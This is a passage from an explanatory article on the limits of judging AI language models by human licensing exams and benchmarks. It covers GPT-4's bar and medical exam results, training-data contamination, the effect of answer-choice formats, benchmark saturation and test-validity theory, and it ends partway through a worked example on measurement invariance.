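# Critiques of Inferring AI Capability from Professional Exams and Benchmark Scores

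## What was claimed from AI exam scores, and who objected?

AI companies often publish test scores to describe what a new system can do. Some of these tests exist only for machines, while others are exams that people take to enter a university or a profession. Researchers disagree about how much such scores reveal about a system's ability to do professional work. The dispute in its current form began in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and featured its exam results prominently in the announcement.

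GPT-4 is a language model, a program that predicts which words come next in a text. OpenAI trained it on internet documents and licensed data, then adjusted it with human feedback so that it would answer a question rather than continue it. Researchers compare such models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, one of the best known, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

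A licensing exam, by contrast, is a test that public authorities require of people who want to practice a profession. Aspiring lawyers in many US states take the two-day Uniform Bar Examination. According to The Bar Examiner's *What Is the UBE?*, multiple-choice questions carry half the weight, essays 30%, and two performance tasks, which simulate legal work, 20%. Future doctors take the US Medical Licensing Examination, three "Steps" spread over medical school and residency, which the USMLE program describes as a test of the ability to apply the knowledge behind safe patient care. For people, the bar exam is one piece of evidence among several, because states also set educational requirements and look into each candidate's character and fitness.

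### OpenAI's results for GPT-4

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-4* (2023), claimed "human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks" but in the same sentence described the model as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios". OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists the model's results on more than thirty exams beside those of the earlier model GPT-3.5. The percentiles compare each score with those of human test-takers.

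| Exam | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Examination | 298 of 400 (about 90th percentile) | 213 of 400 (about 10th) |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 163 (about 88th) | 149 (about 40th) |
| GRE Verbal (graduate school admission) | 169 of 170 (about 99th) | 154 of 170 (about 63rd) |
| GRE Writing | 4 of 6 (about 54th) | 4 of 6 (about 54th) |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 75% | 53% |
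| AP English Literature (high school) | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | rating 392 (below 5th) | rating 260 (below 5th) |

OpenAI's staff took most of the questions from published past papers and commercial practice books, hired graders for the formal essays, and calculated the percentiles from published distributions of human scores. Two outside collaborators, the legal software company Casetext and Stanford's center for legal informatics, CodeX, ran the bar exam. OpenAI did not train the model specifically for the exams. It acknowledged that a minority of the questions had appeared in the model's training data, so for each exam it also scored a version without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

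GPT-4's results were uneven, but its bar exam score soon drew more attention than the rest. It came within a point of the top score on GRE Verbal, did no better than its predecessor on GRE essay writing, and ranked near the bottom in competitive programming.

The main evidence for medicine came from a separate paper by researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023). They tested GPT-4 on two sets of official practice materials for the medical licensing exam. It answered about 87% of the questions correctly when the prompt included five sample questions with answers, and about 84% without them. A human candidate needs roughly 60% to pass. GPT-3.5, with the same five samples, scored 54% on one set and 59% on the other. The researchers also warned about the limits of evaluating models by benchmark, and wrote that much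 work remained before anyone could rely on such models in a clinic.

### How the press and the professions read the scores

Headlines about machine doctors appeared before GPT-4 was released. Axios published *Here come the robot doctors* (2023) in January, after ChatGPT, then based on a version of GPT-3.5, barely passed the medical exam in a research experiment. In March, Karen Sloan of Reuters reported that AI could outperform most law school graduates on the bar exam. She quoted the researchers who ran the test, who wrote that language models "can meet the standard applied to human lawyers" in nearly all US jurisdictions. Their paper reported GPT-4's score as 297, one point below the score in OpenAI's table and well above 273, the highest pass mark in the country.

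The boldest claim came from Illinois Tech's press office, whose *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) said the result proved that a program could perform complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans". Pablo Arredondo, who had worked on the same experiment, was more careful in an interview for Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023). Casetext and CodeX had called the result "a watershed moment", but Arredondo said that GPT-4 alone was not sufficient for professional use and that the technology was "not a robot lawyer". He was a co-founder of Casetext, which had just launched a product for lawyers built on GPT-4. Because Casetext was selling what it said GPT-4 lacked, it had a commercial interest both in promoting the result and in saying that the model alone was not enough.

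Some lawyers used the result to criticize the exam. Above the Law, in the rest of its headline for *New GPT-4 Passes All Sections Of The Uniform Bar Exam* (2023), hoped that this might finally kill the bar exam. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which develops the exam, disagreed, though its officers did not dispute that a machine could do well. Its president, in Gundersen (2023), *An NCBE Anniversary, NextGen Bar Exam Developments, and Thoughts on ChatGPT-4*, called the performance "not that surprising" and doubted that AI would soon replace lawyers' empathy and judgment. Gundersen added that GPT-4 had correctly answered a colleague's legal research question, but that nobody could find the case it cited in support. The organization's head of assessment, in Oranje (2023), *AI and the Bar Exam*, professed disappointment that a system with so much recorded expertise to draw on had not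 earned a perfect score.

Isaac Kohane, a Harvard physician and computer scientist who had tried GPT-4 in a medical setting, judged it "better than many doctors I've observed", Business Insider reported. In August 2023, *Large language models aren't people* (Heaven, 2023) described a "hype machine" driven by such test results, in which people predicted that AI would replace teachers, doctors, journalists and lawyers.

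### From a score to useful work

OpenAI had not claimed that GPT-4 could practice law. To get from a bar exam score to that conclusion, a reader has to accept four separate claims:

1. *The score is correct.* The graders marked the answers properly and compared them with the right group of people. Martínez (2023), in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, disputed exactly this, placing the model below the 69th percentile of July test-takers.
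2. *The score reflects knowledge.* The model worked the answers out from what it had learned about law and was not repeating answers to questions it had already met.
3. *The knowledge amounts to professional skill.* Whatever let the model answer exam questions would also let it find the legal issue in a client's untidy account of a dispute.
4. *The skill yields useful work.* Lawyers who use the model, or clients who rely on it, end up with better, faster or cheaper results once someone has checked for mistakes.

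People routinely make these inferences about human candidates with some justification, but a language model lacks the background that supports them. A graduate who passes the bar has usually spent three years in law school, cannot have memorized a large share of the text on the internet, and has a good deal of ordinary competence that examiners don't need to check.

If any step in the inference from exam score to capability fails, the conclusion is unsupported but may still be true. For example, a model might have memorized every published bar question and still draft excellent contracts. Its exam score would then be no reason to believe that it drafts them well. Both enthusiasts and critics have at times overlooked this.

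### Narayanan and Kapoor's essay

The best-known objection to the GPT-4 scores came the same month from Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student there. Their group at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy had studied a similar error in scientific research that uses machine learning, where information from the test data leaks into the training data and makes a method look better than it is. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, raised two problems with OpenAI's exam results.

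One objection was contamination, the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in a model's training data. If a website posts an old bar question with its answer, and a developer's training set includes that page, the question is contaminated. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that GPT-4 solved old easy problems from the programming site Codeforces but failed on new ones. They argued that OpenAI's check on its other exams was too crude to rule out contamination there. OpenAI had stripped spaces and symbols from each question, picked three random strings of 50 characters, and searched the training data for an exact match to any of them. This method would miss a question whose names and numbers had been changed. OpenAI acknowledged that small differences could hide a match. It also reported that removing the flagged questions had very little effect on the scores, though this is reassuring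 only to the extent that the check flagged the right questions.

A better check would measure similarity of meaning, but Narayanan and Kapoor saw no objective way to decide how similar is too similar. They observed that any two bar exam questions resemble each other more than either resembles a lawyer's daily work, so training on any exam questions might inflate an estimate of real-world usefulness.

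Narayanan and Kapoor's charge of contamination is weakest for the two exams that drew the most attention, the bar exam and the medical exam. They treated the bar exam as an exception. Gundersen noted that the test used released material, not a fresh exam as they had inferred. But the ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reports that the questions came from the July 2022 exam, and that the vast majority of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. For the medical exam, Nori and colleagues used questions behind a paywall, which Narayanan and Kapoor accepted as making memorization less likely.

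Their other objection would apply even if OpenAI had written every question from scratch. They argued that memorization is a matter of degree. A model's training text is so large that it includes something close to nearly any exam question, so the model can answer with shallower reasoning than a person would need. That may be enough for some tasks, but not when a lawyer has to assess a new technology or a court decision from last week. Exams also test subject knowledge more than practical skill, which is hard to test in a standardized way, and so "they overemphasize precisely the thing that language models are good at".

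Narayanan and Kapoor, crediting the linguist Emily Bender, described this as a lack of construct validity. A construct is the ability a test is meant to measure, such as legal competence, which nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence of that ability. For instance, a score on a written traffic quiz is good evidence that someone knows the rules, but not that they can park.

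Several psychologists and AI researchers shared the worry. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind told Heaven that tests of human psychology rely on assumptions that may not hold for language models. Cambridge psychologist Lucy Cheke thought it reasonable to test a system on a particular task, but not to draw conclusions about its general abilities from the result. Computer scientist Ernest Davis told VentureBeat that biology exams don't test whether students know that animals are born, live for a while and die, because every student does, but that nobody could run a barnyard without knowing it.

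Instead of exam scores, Narayanan and Kapoor wanted research on professionals who use AI tools in their jobs. They cited two promising early studies, one of programmers and one of people doing writing tasks, and asked researchers to observe such work closely before producing more numbers. They gave the example of a report that programmers using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, kept 40% of their code exactly as the tool wrote it. If that 40% was boilerplate that programmers would otherwise have copied and pasted, the gain might be negligible.

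The proposal reflects a concern with predictive validity, which is how well a test score predicts performance outside the test. Bar exam scores would have predictive validity for lawyers if those who scored higher later made fewer errors in court filings.

Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that the idea that ChatGPT could replace professionals "remains far-fetched", noting that automation had eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator. Narayanan told VentureBeat that language models were much more likely to augment professionals than to replace them. This forecast needs to be judged separately because it does not follow from their criticism of exams. Even if a bar score is weak evidence that a model can do legal work, that does not make it evidence that the model can't. The census comparison also counts only occupations that disappeared entirely, so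 it would miss an occupation that lost most of its workers.

### Where scores stand in late 2026

In 2025, OpenAI's o3 earned top grades on law school finals, and Above the Law (2025) joked that it would be writing the next bar exam. The leading models now pass the bar and medical exams easily. High scores have become so common that many tests no longer serve their original purpose of telling models apart.

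Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks. For each one, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap, which is the difference that chance alone would commonly produce on a test of that size. They called the result R and defined a saturation index as exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the top scores get closer together. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counted as high or very high saturation.

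The "nearly half" figure depends on how Akhtar and colleagues accounted for benchmark size. They used the square root of the number of questions so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't dominate. Suppose that on a 400-question benchmark the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93%. Treating the 400 questions as 20 gives a saturation index of about 0.93, which is very high. Using all 400 gives about 0.24, which they would class as low. When they tried the full question counts on their own data, the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band. The finding that some benchmarks are much more saturated than others therefore depends less on this choice than the count of 29 does.

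Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show whether privacy matters.

Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as neutral in itself. On a valid benchmark, scores near the ceiling may mean that models have mastered the task, but they may also mean that the test is too small or too narrow to detect remaining weaknesses. The index cannot distinguish these cases because it takes the best score so far as the ceiling and depends only on how closely the top models' scores cluster.

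## How much of an exam score comes from memory or from the format of the questions?

A model can score higher on an exam than its ability on unfamiliar questions would justify. It may have seen the questions, or close variants, in training. The format may also help, because a model given four answers to choose from can guess, rule out the weak ones, or recognize an answer it could not have produced alone. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, most of them on medical exams, the format made a larger difference than memory did.

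### How exam questions get into training data

Developers train language models on text from much of the web, where exam questions circulate in many forms. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) describes four ways test material can get into training data. A crawler can download a benchmark's own files. It can also pick up blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that keep the structure of a question. After the main round of training, developers usually tune a model on sample questions and answers, some of which may resemble a benchmark's. Developers can also add test questions deliberately to raise a model's leaderboard ranking.

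An online copy of an exam question helps a model less if the page leaves out the answer, because the model still has to work it out. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, searched the web for questions from the autumn 2023 edition of the exam that Polish medical graduates must pass. Of the 194 pages they checked with the help of an AI model, 169 contained the same question or an equivalent one, but only 36 gave the correct answer. Many of the others belonged to paid study sites that show the question but hide the answer. For the specialist exam that doctors take later, none of the top results had both the question and the correct answer.

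Contamination is therefore a matter of degree. The clearest case is training data that contains the exact question and its answer. Progressively weaker cases are the same question with different names and numbers, a forum thread about which option is right, and a textbook passage that states the rule needed to answer the question. Human candidates study from textbooks too, and there is no obvious point at which studying becomes cheating.

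Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the data from the later training stages of Olmo 3, an open model, for "semantic duplicates", items with the same content as a test question in different words. They then trained models on such duplicates. Scores rose even on questions from the same benchmark that had no duplicate in the training set, but not on related benchmarks. At realistic rates of contamination, reworded items could raise these scores about as much as exact copies did, or more. Training on items that were merely similar produced no such gain.

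This supports part of what Narayanan and Kapoor suspected, that exam questions in the training data can raise a score without a matching gain in usefulness. It counts against their broadest suggestion that any exam questions might do so, since similarity alone was not enough. It also means that deleting the contaminated questions and rescoring the rest, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, may not remove the inflation, because contamination can also raise scores on questions that were never copied.

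### GPT-4 on old and new programming problems

The best-known evidence of memorization in GPT-4 comes from the programming site Codeforces. Horace He, a machine learning engineer, pointed out that GPT-4 solved 10 of 10 easy problems from before 2021 and 0 of 10 recent ones. If a problem's age made no difference, the chance of its ten solved problems all being the older ones would be about 1 in 185,000.

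To check whether the newer problems were simply harder, Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on problems from different times in 2021. They reported in AI Snake Oil that it regularly solved easy problems from before September 5 but none from after September 12. Its training data ended that month, and the problem-setters are unlikely to have raised the difficulty in that same week. When Narayanan and Kapoor entered only a problem's title, GPT-4 produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, with the round number off by one. The model had no internet access, so the link must have come from its training data.

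Ten failures don't rule out some real ability, since a model that could solve a quarter of new easy problems would fail ten in a row about 6% of the time. Memorization also didn't inflate the Codeforces rating that OpenAI published, because OpenAI had used recent problems. Narayanan and Kapoor couldn't repeat the experiment on the other exams because they didn't know of a clean way to sort those questions by date.

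They also mentioned a sign of memorization that does not depend on dates. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had found that small changes to an MBA exam question fooled ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, though they would not have fooled a person. A reader who tried Mitchell's prompt on GPT-4 reported that it answered correctly every time, so this weakness may have been limited to the older model.

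### OpenAI's search for copied questions

For its other exams, OpenAI looked in the training data for exact matches to three random 50-character stretches of each question. Suppose that an exam includes this invented question:

> On May 3 Baker agreed to sell Lopez a piano for $900. On May 9 a fire at Baker's shop destroyed the piano before Lopez had paid. Can Baker recover the $900?

Suppose also that a study website in the training data has this version, followed by a full explanation of the answer:

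> On June 4 Olson agreed to sell Singh a piano for $750. On June 8 a fire at Olson's shop destroyed the piano before Singh had paid. Can Olson recover the $750?

Without its spaces and symbols, the exam question is a string of 119 characters. One of the three 50-character stretches might be "OnMay3BakeragreedtosellLopezapianofor900OnMay9afir". The question has 70 possible stretches of this length, and the study website contains none of them. The longest passage the two versions share is 28 characters, because a different name, date or price always interrupts the match. The question therefore passes as clean even though the model was trained on the answer.

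The search can also miss copied text because it checks only three stretches of each question, which cover at most 150 characters. If a web page quotes half of a 1,000-character question word for word, the search will still miss it about one time in seven. OpenAI's description also mentions only the pre-training data, the bulk text from the first stage of training. The search can also wrongly flag a question because it shares a stock phrase with an unrelated page.

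Narayanan and Kapoor suggested comparing embeddings instead. These are lists of numbers that represent texts, with similar numbers for similar meanings. But outsiders can search training data only if the developer discloses it, and few do, so most researchers have to rely on indirect signs, each of which can mislead.

| Method | Sign of contamination | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Search the training data | A matching question | Changed wording can hide a match |
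| Compare old and new questions | Lower scores on those published after training | New questions may be easier, harder or recycled |
| Use private questions | Lower scores than on public ones | Private questions can leak |
| Change the wording | Lower scores on the new version | The change may alter the difficulty or the right answer |
| Hide part of a question | The model supplies the missing text | The text may be easy to infer |

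### Exams that the models could not have studied

GPT-4 scored about 87% on the paywalled medical questions that Nori and colleagues used. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) reproduces earlier results in which GPT-4 scored about 86% on MedQA-USMLE, a public benchmark of questions for the same licensing exam. The two sets may differ in difficulty, and people do copy paywalled questions onto the open web. Still, if much of GPT-4's public score had come from memorizing the questions, we would expect a lower score on the paywalled ones.

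A cleaner test is an exam that did not exist when the developers trained the model. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested four open models, all small enough for a hospital to run on its own hardware, on the Spanish exam that decides which medical graduates get which training posts. Candidates took the latest edition on January 24, 2026, after all four models had been released. If the models had relied on memorized answers to earlier exams, they should have scored lower on the new one, but all four scored 1.2 to 4.9 percentage points higher than on the previous seven. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues note that the new exam may have been easier. It also had only 194 questions, which gives each comparison a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the study could have missed a small effect of memory.

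Lasik and colleagues likewise saw no consistent decline in performance on recent editions of the Polish exams. They note that questions recur across editions in the same or very similar form, so even a new exam contains material from earlier ones.

### Asking a model to recall the questions

Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for memorization more directly. In September 2026 they tested 14 models from six developers on 3,076 questions from four public medical benchmarks: MedQA-USMLE; MedMCQA, from Indian entrance exams; MedBullets, a set of practice cases; and PubMedQA, which asks yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts.

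In the normal multiple-choice format, every model beat the 60% pass mark on MedQA-USMLE. The best two, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, reached 94.7%, above the human experts' score of 87%. On MedMCQA, the same two models scored 83.8%, below the experts' 90%.

Nananukul and Kejriwal then showed the models only the answer choices and asked them to reconstruct the question. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each reconstruction matched the original. This test covered 12 of the models and left out PubMedQA, whose answer choices are always the same. The two strongest models reconstructed 26.8% and 25.9% of the questions, and the weakest reconstructed 9.3%.

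A model can match the original question without having memorized it. Anyone who sees the choices "measles", "rubella", "scarlet fever" and "roseola" can guess that the question describes a child with a rash. Nananukul and Kejriwal had an AI model review 120 of the successful reconstructions in two independent passes. Both times, the reviewing model classed 107 as inferable from the choices and textbook knowledge, and it never found one that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original.

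That check was fairly weak because the instructions had discouraged the models from adding patient details. In a better check, Nananukul and Kejriwal asked each model to complete 180 longer questions from their first halves. If a model has memorized a benchmark, naming the benchmark should help it recall the exact text. Naming it made almost no difference, and near-verbatim completions were rare either way (10 of 2,160 with the name and 4 of 2,160 without it).

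Accuracy also remained high on the questions that a model could not reconstruct, averaging 81.0% compared with 88.4% on the rest. Because the models failed to reconstruct about 82% of the questions, removing the entire 7.4-point advantage would lower the average score by only 1.3 points. Even that may overstate the effect of memory, since easy questions are also easier to reconstruct. When Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question, those that had reconstructed it were not significantly more likely to answer it correctly. However, a model may have seen a question before and still fail to reconstruct it, so 1.3 points is not a firm upper limit.

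Results from such probes need a baseline. Lasik and colleagues gave six models a quiz that asked them to pick out the original wording of an exam question from several altered versions. For the spring 2026 exams, which should not have been in any training data, estimated contamination was still between 5% and 24%, depending on the model. The estimates for the 2015 and 2020 exams were about the same.

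Reddy M and Karmakar reached a much more alarming conclusion, reporting signs of memorization for 72.5% of the 513 MMLU questions they tried on six models. Their evidence does not support this figure. In one test, they blanked out the longest word of each question and counted every correct completion as a sign of memory, because they assumed a model without memory would pick words at random. But someone who has never seen a question about how plants turn sunlight into sugar can still fill in "photosynthesis". DeepSeek-R1 got none of the 513 words right, while each of the other models got at least half. Reddy M and Karmakar interpreted this as an unusual kind of memorization, but a fault in how they recorded DeepSeek-R1's answers seems more likely.

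Their web search is more informative. It found a substantial part of the question text online, together with the correct answer, for 13.8% of the questions. They also estimate that contamination added about 4 points to accuracy. They did not measure this effect, but calculated it by multiplying accuracy by the share of contaminated questions and by a fixed factor of 0.4.

### What the answer choices are worth

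Nananukul and Kejriwal also asked the questions without the answer choices and had Claude Sonnet 5 compare each written answer with the official one. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% for the same 12 models on the same 2,576 questions, again without PubMedQA. The grading seems sound, since an outside expert, a veterinarian, fully agreed with 49 of 50 verdicts.

Some of the fall is the loss of lucky guesses. Suppose that a model can answer a share *k* of the questions unaided and picks at random among the four choices on the rest. Its expected multiple-choice score is then

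*k* + (1 − *k*)/4.

For *k* = 50.9%, this comes to 63.2%. Blind guessing can therefore explain at most about 12 of the 31 points, which leaves about 19 unexplained. The same calculation gives similar results for individual models.

| Model | With choices | Without choices | Expected from guessing | Unexplained (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 74.4% | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.7% | 70.5% | 19.1 |
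| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | 61.4% | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 30.1% | 47.6% | 15.2 |
| Mean of 12 models | 82.3% | 50.9% | 63.2% | 19.1 |

To reach 82.3%, the models would have to choose correctly on 64% of the questions that they could not answer unaided. A model that always eliminated two wrong options and guessed between the other two would get only 50% of them right. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from partial knowledge, enough to recognize the right diagnosis in a list but not to name it. Consistent with this, Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues found that in the Spanish exam, between 30% and 45% of the tenth of answers in which each model had the least confidence were right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

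The fall also has causes that have little to do with medical knowledge. Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the choices from every question, including some that make little sense without them. One item asks for "the true statement" about a molar. Many statements about molars are true, and a model that gives one other than the official answer presumably gets no credit.

At least one model also seems to have reasoned for much longer in the multiple-choice setting. Qwen 3.5 9B used about 5,700 tokens (word fragments) per question with the choices and about 530 without them, so its 37-point drop is hard to attribute to the missing choices alone. The 50.9% figure may therefore understate what the models know.

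### Reworked questions and missing images

Lasik and colleagues removed the answer options only from questions that could be answered without them. The best of the 21 models in their study, Qwen3.5-122B, got about 63% of these open questions right.

Lasik and colleagues also changed other questions in three ways, each of which sharply lowered the same model's accuracy on the Polish graduates' exam. Some questions list several numbered statements and offer options such as "1 and 2". When the researchers removed the options and asked for all the true statements, accuracy fell from 84% to 63%. On questions with options such as "answers A and B are correct", it fell from 83% to 55% when the model had to mark every correct answer instead. When they replaced the correct answer with "none of the answers is correct", it fell from 88% to 53%. Across all the exams, these changes lowered the model's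 accuracy by 28 points in English and 31 in Polish.

Lasik and colleagues conclude that standard scores do not reliably reflect medical competence. But the altered questions would be harder for anyone. When a question with three statements loses its five printed options, the test-taker must choose among eight possible combinations. The study reports no scores for doctors on the altered questions, so it cannot show that models depend on the format more than people do.

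Changing the format can also inflate a model's score. MediPhi, a small medical model, rose from 33% to 61% on the graduates' exam when "none of the answers is correct" became the right choice. Lasik and colleagues attribute the increase to a bias toward that option.

A poor format can also hide ability. The medical model Meditron3-70B averaged 17% on an earlier version of the Polish benchmark, whose instructions contained a sample answer, "Correct answer is B". It averaged 56% with simpler instructions and a restriction on what it could output. In the Spanish study, Gemma-3-27B dropped from 77% to 62% on the same 108 questions when it had to give a reason for accepting or rejecting each option.

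Reddy M and Karmakar reworded about 100 MMLU questions but kept the answer choices. The average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% on the original questions to 56.4% on paraphrases, and to 54.5% on versions that described key terms instead of naming them. This is weak evidence of memorization because GPT-4o wrote the new versions, and any rewording that accidentally changed the right answer would also lower accuracy. GPT-4o itself scored 9 points higher on the paraphrases than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the original questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing, which again suggests a technical fault.

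Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested stronger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on medical questions with images. On a set from the New England Journal of Medicine, GPT-5 scored 81% with the images and 68% without them.

A model can sometimes answer an image question from the text alone, so a correct answer without the image is not by itself a sign of memorization. Nori and colleagues found that a text-only GPT-4 got 70% to 80% right on licensing questions that referred to images or charts it could not see. One question showed a photograph of a patient's esophagus, but its text also mentioned ten years of heartburn after late or spicy meals, which was enough to answer it. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues tested two models on image questions and found that accuracy stayed within about 2 points whether they supplied the right image, the wrong one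 or none.

Gu and colleagues excluded such cases by selecting 175 questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. GPT-5 got 66% of them right with the image and 38% without it, above the 20% expected by chance. When Gu and colleagues replaced all the wrong options with options from unrelated questions, its score without the image fell to 20%, so the clue must have been in the original wrong options.

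The models may have memorized these sets of options, as Gu and colleagues suggest. A simpler explanation is that exam writers choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, so the right answer is often the option that has most in common with the others.

Some of Gu and colleagues' other results are less clear. Shuffling the answer options lowered GPT-5's score by ten correct answers out of 175 without the images and raised it by eight with them. The researchers treat the drop as a sign that models rely on the position of an answer and the rise as possible noise, but both changes are small enough that they could be noise.

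In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. If it had only been repeating memorized answers, it would have got nearly all of the altered questions wrong, so it must have used the image in many cases. The drop suggests that it did not use the image in others, though the researchers acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to interpret.

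### How inflated are the scores?

Human candidates see the answer choices too. The 60% pass mark and the experts' 87% on MedQA-USMLE both come from people who could guess and eliminate options. A model that scores 94.7% has therefore beaten the experts under the same rules, and subtracting 31 points from the model alone would be unfair. But the score doesn't show that the model can answer 94.7% of such questions when a doctor asks them without giving choices. It would also be a poor basis for comparing models with doctors if the choices helped models more than they help people. Whether they do is unknown, because none of these studies tested people without the choices.

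Memorization seems to account for most of GPT-4's success on old, easy Codeforces problems. On medical exams, the more careful studies found an effect of about one point or none. Those studies mostly tested open models, and the strongest commercial model in the recall tests was GPT-5.6 Luna. There is much less evidence for law. Reddy M and Karmakar's rewording lowered accuracy on law questions by 20 points, but there were only about 17 questions, so the drop amounts to three or four questions per model.

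These findings do not support the claim that high medical scores are mostly recall, but they also do not rule out contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on reworded questions also raised scores on other questions from the same benchmark. This kind of gain could carry over to a new exam in a familiar style, even if the model remembered no question word for word. Neither a new edition of an exam nor a test of recall would reliably detect it.

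## Does an exam measure in a machine what it measures in a person?

Critics could object that a model's passing score on a bar exam is poor evidence of legal competence, even if the exam was so unlike earlier ones that neither memorization nor a familiar format could explain the score. Examiners wrote the test for people, and they can infer a person's wider abilities from a score only because of traits that people share and a model may lack.

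Any exam covers a small part of what a professional must be able to do. Daniel Koretz, a Harvard testing specialist quoted in No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?*, wrote that scores reflect "a small sample of behavior" and are valuable only if they support conclusions about something larger. With human candidates, examiners can assume much of the rest. Someone who passes the bar can almost certainly notice that a page is missing from a contract, or that a client is avoiding a subject. Law students also tend to acquire knowledge and practical skill together. A model learns mostly from text, and there is no guarantee that it acquires the same practical skills along with the knowledge.

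Students take the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, without calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model's score on such problems would not predict how it does with larger numbers, which language models found difficult. A student who understood the method could use a calculator for the larger numbers.

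Narayanan and Kapoor complained that exams overemphasize what language models are good at, mainly recall. They added in AI Snake Oil that people have internet access at work but not in an exam. A closed-book test therefore rewards a model for knowing things that a working lawyer could look up. The linguist Emily Bender, whom they credited, objected on social media to OpenAI's apparent pride in GPT-4's exam results. She called the use of human exams "a scientific failure", because nobody had established their construct validity for language models.

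### What makes a test valid

The term comes from psychology. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, distinguished four ways to validate a test. The right-hand column applies each one to the bar exam.

| Type of validity | What a researcher shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Scores correlate with a later outcome | High scorers make fewer errors in practice |
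| Concurrent | Scores correlate with an outcome measured at about the same time | High scorers do better in this term's legal clinic |
| Content | The questions are a systematic sample of a defined set of tasks | The exam samples the tasks of a new lawyer |
| Construct | The score reflects an underlying quality that no single outcome defines | The exam measures legal competence |

Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people". To support a claim about a construct, researchers predict how it should relate to other things and then check. In their example, a test that supposedly measures proneness to anxiety correlates with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. This alone is weak evidence, since the test might instead measure ambition, and ambitious students might sweat too. But the test also correlates with fraternity brothers'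 ratings of tenseness and with another anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. A different pattern would be expected if the test measured ambition. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of laws that connects a construct to observations and to other constructs a nomological network.

For the bar exam, every observation in such a network would come from people. Researchers who want to claim that the exam measures legal competence in a model need to repeat at least some of those observations with models.

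Cronbach and Meehl reasoned that if coaching raises pupils' test scores but doesn't improve their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Spiesberger and colleagues found a similar result when they trained a model on reworded test questions. Its scores rose on the benchmark the questions came from but not on related ones.

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, combined the different types of validity into one. On this view, validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not the test itself, so the same exam can be valid for one conclusion and invalid for another. Messick held that whether a score's meaning carries over from one group to another is an empirical question.

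Messick named two threats to validity. A test may leave out part of what it is meant to measure, as a written exam leaves out interviewing a client. The score may also depend on something irrelevant, which can make the test too easy or too hard for some test-takers. The medical questions whose wrong options gave away the answer were too easy for GPT-5 in this sense. The instructions used with the Polish exams made them too hard for Meditron3-70B and held its score to 17%.

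Messick also warned that people disagree about what counts as irrelevant, and recall is a good example. Lawyers need to know the law, so a model's excellent memory for it is a professional asset. At worst, the exam gives recall too much weight.

### When scores are comparable

Psychologists have a formal condition for comparing two groups' scores, called measurement invariance:

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability).

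For test scores to be comparable across groups, knowing someone's group must not help us predict their score once we know their ability. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that nobody should treat a model's score on a human test as equivalent to a person's without checking this condition.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Experienced lawyers grade the practical work of many human candidates from 0 to 100. The grades, which we can call skill, average 60 with a standard deviation of 8. Each candidate's exam score is

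score = 10 + skill + luck,

where luck averages zero and has a standard deviation of 6. Exam scores then average 70 with a standard deviation of 10, and their correlation with skill is 0.8. The best straight-line prediction of skill is

predicted skill = 60 + 0.64 × (score − 70).

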